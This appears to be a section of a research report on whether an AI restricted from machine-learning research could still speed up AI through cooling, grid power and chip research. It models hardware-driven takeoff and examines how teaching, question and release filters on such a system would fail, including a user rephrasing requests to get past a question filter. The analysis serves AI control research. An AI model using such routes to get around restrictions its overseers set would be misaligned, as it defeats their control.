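A restricted AI system could increase compute without changing any chip, by reducing the power a data centre uses for cooling or by getting more electricity to the site. Neither task requires knowledge of machine learning, so premise 1 is easy to defend here. However, modern AI data centres already use little power for cooling, so better cooling would add only a few per cent to their compute. Extra electricity could add much more, but AI has so far done little to supply it.

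### Why power became a limit

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* by the International Energy Agency (IEA). Demand from AI-focused sites grew by 50 per cent that year. The agency expects data centres to use about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, only 3 per cent of the world's electricity. The shortage is local because developers want hundreds of megawatts in one place within a year or two, which grids can rarely deliver. The record for power capacity at a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. A chart in the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) shows the waits for gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and new transmission lines on a scale that runs to six years.

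The United States has a particular problem because its electricity demand barely grew between 2000 and 2023. Rob Gramlich, a grid consultant, told Fortune (2026) that the industry had "got out of practice on building new infrastructure". PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states and Washington, DC, fell 6.6 gigawatts short of its reliability target in a December 2025 auction to reserve power plants for 2027–28. US developers also slowed down, adding 25 gigawatts to their plans in the last quarter of 2025, half as much as in the quarter before, according to the consultancy Wood Mackenzie (cited in Munis, 2026, *‘A bend in the trajectory’*). Even so, 25 gigawatts is close to the roughly 30 gigawatts that Epoch AI estimates all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need.

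Forecasters disagree about how much the shortage will slow construction. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, expect American data centres to use 649 terawatt-hours in 2030, about two-thirds of the IEA's worldwide figure. Their model, from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, follows equipment shipments and leaves out possible changes in the availability of grid power, which may partly explain why the forecasts differ.

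Some developers avoid the wait by generating their own power. xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). Ostrovsky thinks US supply will probably keep up with demand, because electricity costs little compared with chips, so companies that can afford the chips can afford the power. That is persuasive over five or ten years, but in the short term turbines are also scarce. Orders rose 70 per cent in 2025, and the IEA calculates that a site relying on its own gas plant has to build 30 to 70 per cent more generating capacity than its demand requires.

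### What a lower PUE is worth

A data centre that can buy all the electricity it wants only saves money by cutting waste. If its grid connection is full, each megawatt saved on cooling can run more accelerators. But the owner must be able to get those accelerators, and the IEA expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory to last until at least the end of 2027. When chips are scarcer than power, a more efficient site may use accelerators that would otherwise have run elsewhere, leaving the world's total compute unchanged.

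With site power fixed, the extra power for computing depends only on PUE, the ratio of total power to computing power:

gain = old PUE ÷ new PUE − 1

The table applies this to a 100-megawatt site. The last column shows how long it would take for better chips to provide the same gain, based on an estimate in Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024).

| Change in PUE | Computing power before (MW) | Computing power after (MW) | Gain | Equivalent progress in chips |
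|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.50 to 1.50 | 40.0 | 66.7 | 67% | 18 months |
| 1.50 to 1.10 | 66.7 | 90.9 | 36% | 11 months |
| 1.10 to 1.05 | 90.9 | 95.2 | 5% | 7 weeks |

The industry has already made most of the large efficiency gains. Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026*, report that the average PUE fell from 2.50 in 2007 to 1.65 in 2014, as operators raised air temperatures and stopped hot and cold air from mixing. It has since fallen only to 1.52, mainly because old buildings remain in use. The average is 1.36 when larger sites are given more weight, according to Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026).

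AI data centres are newer and often use liquid cooling. Smith and colleagues estimate that the average PUE of AI data centres in the United States was 1.145 in 2024 and will be 1.136 in 2030. PUE cannot go below 1, so perfect cooling and power systems would give the average AI site only 14.5 per cent more computing power from the same electricity. Improvements in chip efficiency provide the same gain in about five months. At 40 per cent a year, FLOP per joule would rise 29-fold in a decade, and its physical limits are much further away.

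Annual averages may understate the possible gain, because a grid connection must supply enough power to run every chip on the hottest afternoon. Epoch AI estimates that large AI data centres have a PUE of about 1.4 at peak operation, a rough figure that averages two other estimates. Reducing it to 1.2 would allow the same connection to power 17 per cent more computing equipment. For a site already at its power limit, an invention that saves power in a heatwave is therefore more valuable than one that saves the same energy over the winter.

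PUE can also miss power savings, because it counts the fans inside servers as computing equipment. Suppose a site uses 80 megawatts for servers, including 4 megawatts for their fans, and 8 megawatts for everything else. Its PUE is 1.10. If liquid cooling replaces the fans and nothing else changes, total power falls from 88 to 84 megawatts, but PUE rises slightly, to 1.105. Water use also complicates comparisons, because a site that uses more water can often achieve a lower PUE, as *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency* notes.

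Idle chips can waste more of a site's potential than cooling does. *From Chips to Grids*, by the Berlin think tank interface, reports that clusters shared by several customers typically use only 30 to 40 per cent of their computing capacity and often leave part of their grid connection unused. Raising use from 35 to 40 per cent would produce 14 per cent more computation with the same chips, the same gain as eliminating all cooling and power losses at the average AI site. This would use more energy but would not necessarily require a larger grid connection.

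### Learned control of cooling plants

A large cooling plant has chillers, pumps, fans and cooling towers, and a change to one affects the others. Colder water lets the fans slow down, for example, but makes the chillers work harder. The best settings also vary with the weather and the load. Engineers traditionally handle this with fixed rules, which a controller that learns from the plant's records may be able to improve on.

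In 2016, DeepMind tested a system that recommended cooling settings at a Google data centre. It trained neural networks on readings from thousands of sensors to predict future power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a site's total energy use to the energy used by its computing equipment. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour so that the system could reject settings that might break operating limits. Google reported that cooling used 40 per cent less energy when operators followed the recommendations. This reduced total overhead, which also includes electrical losses, by 15 per cent. If the site had Google's average PUE at the time, about 1.12, the new figure would be 1.102. With total power unchanged, the site would have only 1.6 per cent more power for computing.

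By 2018 Google was letting an AI system directly control the cooling at several data centres. Every five minutes the system read the sensors, predicted the effect of many combinations of actions, and chose the one that should use the least energy within safety limits. A separate local controller checked each instruction before carrying it out, and operators could take over at any time. Energy savings grew from about 12 per cent to about 30 per cent over nine months as the system collected data. One operator noticed that the system had learned to use winter weather to make colder water than usual.

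Lazic and colleagues at Google used a simpler method in the same year. *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) describes how their controller made small, safe changes to fan speeds and water valves, fitted a linear model to the results, and used the model to plan its settings. The controller kept a large data centre at safe temperatures at reasonable cost, although it started with little or no information about the plant.

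Later field results are smaller than Google's. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes live trials that DeepMind and Google ran at two commercial facilities with Trane, a supplier of building management systems. The learned controllers saved about 9 per cent of energy at one facility and 13 per cent at the other. *Reinforcement Learning Testbed for Power-Consumption Optimization* (Moriyama, De Magistris and colleagues, 2018) reported a 22 per cent improvement, but in a simulated data centre. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, warns that simplified load assumptions inflate simulated results, and that learned controllers have performed worse in the field as conditions changed.

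The next table shows how much more computing such savings would allow. It assumes that each watt of computing needs 0.10 watts of cooling at a modern AI site and 0.40 watts at an older one, and that the savings also hold at peak load.

| Cut in cooling energy | Extra computing power, AI site (PUE 1.145) | Extra computing power, older site (PUE 1.52) |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 0.8% | 2.4% |
| 13% | 1.1% | 3.5% |
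| 40% | 3.6% | 12% |

Learned control therefore helps most in the older buildings that house few of the largest AI systems.

### Cooling inside the chip

In most liquid-cooled servers, coolant flows through a metal plate on top of the chip. Layers of material between the plate and the silicon slow the flow of heat. In September 2025 Microsoft announced tests of a design without these layers, in which coolant flows through roughly hair-width channels etched into the back of the chip. Microsoft and the Swiss start-up Corintis used AI to arrange the channels in a pattern like the veins of a leaf, so that more coolant reaches the chip's hottest spots.

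In laboratory tests, Microsoft's cooling channels removed heat up to three times as well as a cold plate and cut the maximum temperature rise inside a GPU by 65 per cent. A chip that ran 40 °C hotter than its coolant with a cold plate would run only 14 °C hotter with the channels, so the data centre could supply coolant 26 °C warmer and keep the chip at the same temperature. Outdoor air can cool liquid that warm in most climates, so chillers would run less often. Microsoft did not separate the effect of the channels' AI-designed pattern from that of bringing the liquid closer to the silicon, which would help even with straight channels.

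The PUE ceiling limits what the design can save on chillers, but the design can also improve the chips' performance. Cooler transistors leak less current, which raises FLOP per joule, and a well-cooled chip can run faster for short periods of heavy demand. Better cooling could also make it practical to stack processors and memory. Microsoft still has to show that factories can etch the channels without weakening the silicon and that the packages won't leak coolant. It said it was looking into using the channels in its own future chips, but did not announce a product.

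Microsoft also used AI to find a new coolant for immersion cooling, in which operators submerge whole servers in a fluid that does not conduct electricity. Some of these fluids contain PFAS chemicals, which regulators want to restrict. In May 2025 the company said Microsoft Discovery, its AI platform for scientific research, had found a PFAS-free candidate in about 200 hours. Researchers then made the fluid and showed a computer running in it.

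This is a stronger result than most AI-proposed crystals for chips, because chemists made the fluid and it worked in a demonstration. But Microsoft apparently published no measurements of how much energy the fluid would save in a data centre. A replacement for PFAS coolants would mainly keep immersion cooling available. A commercial product would need years of testing for toxicity, fire risk and damage to electronics.

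### Getting more electricity to the site

Grid planning is where AI is closest to delivering more power. Before a large power plant or data centre connects to the grid, engineers simulate the flow of electricity to check that no line would overload if another failed. Projects wait in a queue for these studies, and when one drops out, the engineers may have to repeat the calculations for the rest. More than 2,500 gigawatts of projects worldwide are stuck in these queues, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*.

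Better software can greatly shorten the studies. MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, tested a program from Pearl Street Technologies that took ten days to reproduce a study that had taken almost two years. The program relies mainly on conventional simulation and optimisation, so the speedup does not require a learned model. Google and its sister company Tapestry agreed in 2025 to build AI tools for PJM's queue, and PV Tech's *AI data centre demand to ‘more than double’ by 2030* mentions US government funding for similar work. A faster study brings a project forward only if the project does not then have to wait for a transformer or a new line.

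Grid operators can avoid part of that wait by using existing lines better. Heat limits how much current a line can carry, so wind and cold weather raise its capacity. Operators usually assume hot, still conditions, but with sensors and good forecasts they can use the extra capacity when it exists. The IEA estimates that such technologies, together with more flexible connection rules, could allow up to 1,600 gigawatts of the queued projects to connect in the near term. Much of this depends on regulators, and the estimate does not isolate AI's contribution.

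Data centres could also connect to the grid sooner if they agreed to use less power when demand peaks. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that the US grid could supply 76 gigawatts of new demand if data centres cut their annual energy use by 0.25 per cent at peak times. A site that opened even a few months earlier under such an agreement would gain far more computation than it gave up. In a 2025 test in Phoenix, the start-up Emerald AI cut the power use of a 256-GPU cluster by 25 per cent for three hours by slowing or pausing less urgent jobs. The cluster was tiny, however, and a developer may be reluctant to pause its most important training run.

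Fusion is much further off. A tokamak, the most common type of experimental reactor, uses magnets to hold a plasma at more than 100 million °C, and the plasma can escape within milliseconds. In 2022 DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained a controller by reinforcement learning in a simulator, rewarding it for keeping the plasma in a chosen shape and position. The controller then ran a real tokamak in Lausanne, adjusting the voltages on 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. It produced several plasma shapes and briefly held two separate plasmas at once. In 2024 a Princeton-led team used a similar method on a reactor in San Diego to predict a common instability up to 300 milliseconds ahead and steer the plasma away from it.

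Neither reactor generates electricity, and the one in Lausanne can sustain a plasma for only about three seconds. No tokamak has released more fusion power than its heating systems put into the plasma. Google DeepMind is working on plasma control with Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a US company that plans to open its first power plant in the early 2030s. Google has agreed to buy 200 megawatts from the plant. To open it on time, its builders will also have to solve problems that control software cannot, such as finding materials that survive years of neutron damage.

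### What the work requires a system to know

Searching for coolants requires chemistry, designing cooling channels requires fluid dynamics and a map of where the chip gets hot, and grid connection studies require electrical engineering. People could give a restricted system the heat map in watts per square millimetre without describing the programs that generate the heat. A priority list is enough for a scheduler to select jobs that can safely be paused.

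The cooling controllers are a harder case. Google's 2016 system consists of neural networks, which an AI under the exclusion could not design. Lazic and colleagues' linear model is closer to ordinary control engineering, where fitting a model to measurements is routine. If developers excluded that too, the AI would lose a basic tool for running chemical plants and power stations, but allowing it would let the AI do much of the work of a learned controller.

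People would want nearly all of this research even if they had no interest in computing. Trane's customers want cheaper air conditioning, and electric cars and heat pumps also need grid connections. The IEA estimates that proven uses of AI could save 13 exajoules of energy a year by 2035 if companies and governments removed the obstacles to adopting them. That is nearly four times the electricity the IEA expects data centres to use in 2030.

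## Automated hardware research in models of AI takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from doing a modest share of cognitive work to doing nearly all of it. Forecasters and economists usually model it as a feedback loop in which AI does research that makes AI better or cheaper, and the improved AI then does more research. Past returns to research suggest that chip research would keep speeding up if AI did all of it, until factories or the laws of physics limited it. In most of these models, however, AI automates software research first, and a machine learning exclusion rules out that step.

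### A growth equation for chips

A standard equation from the economics of innovation can describe hardware research:

g = a × L × H^(−1/r)

Hardware progress can be modelled as g = aLH^(-1/r), where H is FLOP per dollar, g is its growth rate, L is research effort, a is a constant and r measures the returns to research. The last factor, H^(-1/r), shrinks as chips improve, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. If L never changed and r were 2, each doubling of H would cut the growth rate by about 30 per cent. To keep growth steady, L has to rise in proportion to H^(1/r), so H doubles r times for each doubling of research effort.

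People supply nearly all of L today. A better chip does not produce more engineers, but it lets a company run more AI systems as researchers. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) estimates that enough computing power to match a human brain cost about $10 an hour. The brain performs perhaps 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and an Nvidia A100, which performed about 10¹⁴, rented for $1 an hour. If FLOP per dollar doubles, the price falls to $5 an hour and the same budget runs twice as many AI researchers.

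Suppose AI does all hardware research on a fixed budget, so that L = c × H for some constant c. Then:

g = a × c × H × H^(−1/r) = a × c × H^(1 − 1/r)

If r is greater than 1, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as chips improve. If r is 1, growth is steady, and if r is less than 1, it slows down.

With r = 2, the growth rate rises with the square root of H. Each doubling of H multiplies the growth rate by about 1.4, so each doubling takes about 71 per cent as long as the one before. If the first took 20 months, the next four would take about 14, 10, 7 and 5 months. Even an unlimited number of doublings would take less than six years in total. No real technology can double without limit, so the equation must stop being accurate before then.

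Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) give human population as a historical example of accelerating growth in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* The population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and the next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. More people produced more ideas about farming, and better farming fed more people. Population growth has since slowed, and Davidson et al. expect any accelerating technology to level off eventually too.

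### What a manufacturing delay changes

A new chip design on an existing process takes about a year to reach customers, and a new manufacturing process takes several years. The calculations so far have ignored these delays and assumed that AI researchers switch to a better chip as soon as it is invented. The table shows the effect of such delays when r is 2. It assumes that FLOP per dollar was growing 1.5 times a year before AI took over the research, that AI starts with the same research effort as the people it replaces, and that its effort then depends on the chips already in use. The figures are for the newest design and start at 1.

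| Years after AI takes over | Steady growth of 1.5× a year | No delay | One-year delay | Three-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 6.5 | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 28 | 11 | 9.3 |
| 5 | 7.6 | no finite value | 33 | 20 |

Delays make little difference in the first two years, because chips that people had already designed keep coming into use and add to the research effort. Later, any fixed delay keeps H finite, although its growth still accelerates, whereas without a delay H becomes infinite just before the end of year five.

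Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a general limit for AI development with a delay τ. A small gain cannot grow faster than ln R ÷ τ, where R compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. Adding researchers or money brings the loop closer to this limit but cannot push it past the limit. In the chip equation, R is r. With r = 2, the growth rate can at most double each year in the long run if the delay is one year, and can rise by at most 26 per cent a year if the delay is three years. The delay does not affect whether progress accelerates, which depends on whether r is above 1.

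### Hardware in Davidson's 2023 model

Davidson's report, written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, was an early attempt to put all of this into one model. It measures takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. It weights each task by how much people earned from it in 2020. "Readily" means that employers would find automation profitable and could carry it out within a year. Davidson's best guess for this period was about three years.

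In the model, AI gains extra computing when investors buy more chips and when AI improves algorithms or hardware. The model's evidence on hardware implies an r of about 5, meaning that each doubling of all the inputs to hardware research has recently coincided with about five doublings of FLOP per dollar. The model also includes a penalty for adding many researchers at once and a limit on how far AI can make up for tasks it cannot do.

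In Davidson's median scenario, software still provides most of the gains during takeoff, although hardware also improves much faster than usual. Better algorithms can run on existing chips, while better hardware must first be manufactured. The scenario's dates are outdated. In it, investors start spending heavily on AI in about 2034, but they have already been doing so for years. This error is about investment, so it isn't evidence against the estimate of r.

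The model also allows for an initial jump in research effort, before anyone has made a better chip. Training an AI system takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so a developer that has just trained an AI that is good at chip research could run a very large number of copies at once. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill separate this initial speed-up from acceleration, because the jump could be large even if r were below 1 and progress slowed down afterwards.

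### Three loops and their odds

Forethought treats chip research and chip production as separate loops. The chip technology loop covers all research and design work at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. In the chip production loop, robots also mine the materials and build and run the factories. The table gives Forethought's estimates for these two loops and for software.

| Loop | Chance that it accelerates on its own | Possible gain before physical limits |
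|---|---|---|
| Software | 50% | 10¹²-fold |
| Chip technology | 65% | 10⁶-fold |
| Chip production | 80% | 10⁵-fold, using energy captured on Earth |

Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at 75 per cent for the first two loops together and 90 per cent for all three. These estimates do not account for regulation, conflict or anything else people might do to slow AI down.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill explain the estimate for chip technology in steps:

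1. Doubling all the inputs to hardware research has brought about five doublings of FLOP per dollar, so r is about 5.
2. If thinking makes up 60 per cent of those inputs, doubling the thinking alone gives an r of about 3.
3. A better chip runs more copies of an AI system and can also train a more capable one. Counting both effects roughly doubles r, to 6.
4. Researchers have already made the easier discoveries, which brings r back down to perhaps 4.

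They then lower their estimate of r by an unspecified amount because some experts believe today's chip technology is close to its limits, but they still think r is "comfortably above 1". For software, they cite an estimate of 1.2 (range 0.4 to 3.6), so the case for acceleration looks stronger for chips than for algorithms.

The 65 per cent figure reflects doubts about the evidence and does not follow from these steps. If r were known to be 4, acceleration would be certain in this model. The three researchers describe their work as a rough note in which they have limited confidence. The adjustment in step 2 matters most for a restricted system, because it depends on what share of chip research an AI could do just by thinking.

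Forethought expects AI companies to automate software research first, because they can record their own engineers at work and test programs on a computer within minutes. Chip research involves more kinds of tasks, many of which experts teach to apprentices in person, and the final test is often a physical experiment. A developer that trained a system only for hardware would be trying to reverse this order. Forethought considers takeoffs that depend on chips "under-analysed".

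### When research sectors help one another

An AI system's research effort depends on algorithms as well as chips. Let S be algorithmic efficiency and H be computing power per dollar. If AI does both kinds of research on a fixed budget, its effort in each is proportional to S × H, so the growth rate of effort is the sum of the growth rates of S and H. In steady growth, S grows r_S times as fast as effort, and H grows r_H times as fast. Steady growth is therefore possible only if r_S + r_H = 1. If the sum is larger, progress accelerates.

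Two weak loops can therefore cause acceleration together. If r were 0.6 for both software and chips, each loop would fade on its own, but the sum of 1.2 would be enough. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill combine their loops using the same addition rule.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, National Bureau of Economic Research, 2026) extends the idea to a network of research sectors. Automation in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher economic output pays for more research everywhere. Growth becomes explosive when these loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, complete automation of software research and 5 per cent automation in other sectors led to infinite growth within six years.

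The infinite growth comes from the equations and is not a forecast. The simulation does suggest that a little automation elsewhere can be enough once software research is fully automated. But a restricted system would start from nearly the opposite position, with chip research automated and software research not.

Cunningham and colleagues also begin with software and hold compute fixed in their baseline. They calculate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They estimate that the gain per point has been about 9 per cent since the launch of coding agents, though it appears to be rising. In a note for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI capabilities, two of the nine economists call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they cannot rule out a long and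 rapid acceleration.

In Cunningham and colleagues' economic loop, AI's output pays for more compute and data, which make AI more capable and raise its output further. The loop sustains acceleration by itself if the product of two percentages is greater than 1: the percentage rise in output from 1 per cent more capability, and the percentage rise in capability from 1 per cent more compute and data. "Output" can mean a single AI company's revenue, so the loop could begin before AI noticeably changes the wider economy.

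### AI designs the chips, people write the software

None of these publications isolates the case that matters most for a machine learning exclusion, in which AI automates hardware research while humans still do the software research. In the equations, if r is above 1 for hardware, chip research accelerates even if algorithms never improve. The nearest published estimate is Forethought's 65 per cent for the chip technology loop alone, which assumes that AI does all of the research and design at chip companies. AlphaChip and the agent that designed VerCore do only a small part of that work.

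Human software research would help the loop even if r were below 1. When people find a more efficient algorithm, the developer can use it to run more copies of the restricted system on the same chips. In the two-sector equation, the growth rate of H then settles at r ÷ (1 − r) times the growth rate of S. With r = 0.5, the two rates are equal, so if people kept tripling algorithmic efficiency every year, as they have recently, FLOP per dollar would eventually triple every year too, compared with growth of 1.5 times a year today. The exclusion stops the system from inventing new training methods, but people could still use new methods to build its next version.

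The equation also leaves out any help that extra compute gives the human software researchers, so it may understate the total. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that a shortage of compute for experiments may slow their progress.

Cunningham and colleagues' threshold can be adapted to show what such a loop would require. They assume that each 2.7-fold increase in compute adds 6.5 points of capability, and their condition for acceleration is:

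r × productivity gain per point × 6.5 > 1

A threshold of 15 per cent corresponds to an r of about 1 for software. For chips, r should be 3, because the formula already includes the gain in capability for which Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill raised their estimate from 3 to 6. This lowers the threshold to about 5 per cent. At that rate, chip research as a whole would have to become more than three times as productive over the 24 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

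Nobody has published a measurement that broad. ArchAgent's estimated three- to fivefold speedup applies only to writing cache policies. Chip companies could provide better evidence by reporting how much sooner their teams finish a complete design or process with AI, and how much of the time saved is then lost at the factory.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) criticizes models in which quantity can always replace quality. Such a model implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, a leading researcher behind OpenAI's early GPT models. The same problem applies to chip research, where a thousand copies of a system that doesn't understand etching may achieve less than one good process engineer. A developer could get around this limit by using the new chips to train a better system, but that takes longer than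 starting more copies.

The opposite case has received much more attention. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that AI that fully automated AI development could create dramatically more advanced systems within months, using a fixed amount of computing power. A chip loop cannot move that fast while each round requires manufacturing new chips. An exclusion that worked would therefore block the fastest loop but leave open a slower one that, judging by past returns, is more likely to keep accelerating.

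### The growing effort behind Moore's law

A sceptic can point out that chip research has been getting harder for decades. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb found that keeping up this pace took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Cunningham and colleagues cite this as evidence that steady progress in semiconductors needs ever more research.

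The same figures support a high r. An 18-fold increase is about 4.2 doublings of effort. Over those 43 years, transistor numbers doubled about 21 times under Moore's law, or five times for each doubling of effort. Because research got harder, progress with a human workforce slows unless companies keep hiring. If AIs did the research, the improved chips would supply the extra effort, and with an r of 5 they would supply far more than the next doubling needs.

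This reply is less conclusive than it seems, because transistor numbers are not the same as FLOP per dollar and the next five doublings may be harder than the last five. Bloom and colleagues also measured effort by how much companies spent on research. That money paid for laboratories, test wafers and machines as well as people's thinking, and a better AI researcher does not automatically provide those physical inputs.

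### Experiments that thinking cannot replace

Different assumptions about laboratory work lead to very different results. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill assume that thinking accounts for 60 per cent of research, no matter how much thinking is done. An r of 5 for all inputs then becomes 3 for thinking alone, and the latter would stay above 1 as long as thinking made up more than 20 per cent of research.

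Davidson's earlier model makes thinking less useful as it becomes abundant. With T for the amount of thinking and P for the amount of physical work, both set to 1 today, and a 60 per cent share for thinking, research effort is:

effort = (0.6 × T^ρ + 0.4 × P^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ describes how well one input can replace the other, and Davidson sets it at −0.5. If physical work stays at today's level, ten times as much cognitive labour raises research effort 2.9-fold, and a hundred times as much raises it 4.7-fold. Even unlimited cognitive labour cannot raise it more than 6.25-fold. Davidson similarly finds that unlimited cognitive labour would raise economic output only about fourfold if machines, buildings and technology stayed the same.

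Under this assumption, a restricted system that only thinks can make chip research much faster for a while but cannot keep it accelerating. If research effort rose 6.25-fold at once and r for all inputs were 5, FLOP per dollar would improve a hundredfold in about three years, compared with about 11 years at the present pace. This is an upper limit on the speedup, since it requires unlimited thinking and factories that adopt each improvement immediately.

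A company that earns more from better AI can buy more test wafers and build more laboratories, and simulation can replace some experiments. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over tasks quickly enough. But some experiments have to be done in sequence, as they were in developing the EUV light source, and more money helps much less with these than with experiments that can run in parallel.

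Davidson's penalty for adding many researchers at once slows the acceleration but leaves the threshold at 1, as long as r comes from long-run data. The penalty accounts for problems such as two teams pursuing the same idea, because of which doubling the staff may increase progress by less than half. With r = 2, if research output grew only with the square root of effort, each doubling of H would multiply the growth rate by about 1.2 instead of 1.4.

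### How far chips can improve

Physics sets a minimum energy for computing. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least this much heat:

energy = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature above absolute zero. At room temperature the minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Equipment that performs 10¹² FLOP per joule, as in the earlier data centre example, uses enough energy on each FLOP to erase about 350 million bits at this minimum.

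Forethought estimates that chip technology could improve about a millionfold before it came close to Landauer's limit. A millionfold improvement from 10¹² FLOP per joule would leave enough energy per FLOP to erase about 350 bits. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle go further. Forethought expects only about a hundredfold improvement within today's technology. Landauer's limit applies to energy, so FLOP per dollar could also rise through cheaper chips and electricity.

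Such limits should end the acceleration well before they end progress. In one of Burtsev's formulas, the difficulty of further progress is inversely proportional to the number of orders of magnitude of improvement left. For chips, r therefore falls in proportion to the orders of magnitude left. If r starts at 4, it reaches 1 when a quarter of them remain. The acceleration would then end after a 32-fold gain if there were room for a hundredfold improvement, and after a gain of about 32,000-fold if there were room for a millionfold improvement. Burtsev chose the formula for its simplicity and did not derive it from data on chips, so the exact turning point is not a reliable estimate.

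Even the smaller limit would allow large gains in AI capability. The two estimates of how much extra compute improves AI imply that a hundredfold increase, without better algorithms, would provide about 0.75 to 1.25 times the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Forethought equates a millionfold increase with roughly two jumps the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

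## Separating compute-relevant results from general physics

A developer could try to close the hardware route by extending the machine learning exclusion to hardware research. According to Premise 5, this would remove most of what makes the restricted system useful. That seems right for materials, cooling and energy, because the same results are useful for batteries, hospitals and power grids. The premise is weaker for chip design and factory know-how, which a developer could exclude without giving up much physics.

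### Three places to draw the line

A teaching filter keeps hardware knowledge out of the system's training data. A question filter rejects requests about hardware. A release filter lets the system work on anything in its fields, but people or software hold back answers that would help someone build faster computers.

Drexler's 2015 proposal contains a version of each. Knowledge metering, which controls what each specialist learns, is a teaching filter. For questions and answers, Drexler suggests fixed interfaces that accept and return only specialised descriptions, such as equations or engineering specifications. One component talks to the user, another turns the conversation into a physical description of the task, and the engineering components receive only that description. Tasks can also carry clues about the outside world, so Drexler would restart a specialist from the same saved state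 for each task to prevent it from accumulating clues across tasks.

These measures can conflict. The system learns less about the world from a purely physical description, but a question filter may then find nothing to reject, as happens with a chip specification that isn't labelled as one. People would have to apply the filter earlier, while the user is still explaining what the result is for.

Drexler also explains that metering can keep out information a system can't work out for itself. A system can't guess the vocabulary of a language it has never seen, because the words are accidents of history. It also can't deduce physical quantities such as the mass of the electron from logic, and much of chemistry depends on them. But anyone who trains a system in physics has to supply those quantities, and much of chemistry then follows from them.

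### Five results and what the filters would catch

Suppose a developer sets all three filters to stop results that increase compute, and the system then produces five inventions.

| Result | Teaching filter catches | Question filter catches | Release filter catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resistance metal film | Papers on chip wiring | Requests that mention chips | Any film that beats copper at the same thickness |
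| General-purpose interatomic potential | Versions based on neural networks | Almost nothing | The whole tool or none of it |
| Photoresist | Most of the specialised chemistry | Most requests | Most resists |
| Non-conducting coolant | Papers on server cooling | Requests that mention servers | Any insulating fluid that carries heat well |
| Stronger fusion magnet | Papers on fusion reactors | Requests that mention power plants | Any magnet above a set field strength |

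The teaching filter would not prevent work on the metal film, because how surfaces scatter electrons is textbook physics. Klaus Fuchs published the surface part of the wire formula in 1938, two decades before the first integrated circuits. A user could get past the question filter by asking which metals still conduct well in films 2 nanometres thick, which a sensor maker might reasonably ask. The release filter works better because a rule can compare a film's resistance with copper's. But it would also withhold the film from sensor makers, and it would miss a paper that described only the metal's electronic structure, from which a chipmaker could calculate the resistance.

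An interatomic potential is a function that gives the energy of any arrangement of atoms, and therefore the force on each one. Chemists use such functions to simulate how a battery wears out or how steel cracks, and chip engineers can use the same function to simulate how a thin film grows. The machine learning exclusion would stop the system from designing a neural network version, but not from fitting a simpler formula to atomic forces, as physicists were doing a century ago. Nothing in the finished function marks it as hardware research, so the developer has to release all of it or none. As a compromise, the developer could keep the potential on its own computers and screen each calculation that outsiders request. That might catch a simulation of hafnium oxide on silicon, but every battery chemist would then need the developer's permission.

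Photoresist, the light-sensitive film used in lithography, is the easiest of the five to separate. In a common type, light releases an acid. When the wafer is heated, the acid changes the surrounding polymer so that a liquid can wash the exposed areas away. The most advanced resists must respond to light at 13.5 nanometres, a wavelength few people outside chip making use, so the wavelength alone would identify most requests about them. The filters would miss general photochemistry, which a good chemist could use to work towards a resist. If developers excluded that too, they would lose research on light-cured dental fillings and resins for 3D printing.

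A user who asks for a coolant for electric-car batteries may receive a fluid that also works for servers. To prevent this, the developer would also have to block coolants for cars, transformers and radar equipment. The developer has little reason to do so, because better cooling would add very little computing power at a modern AI data centre.

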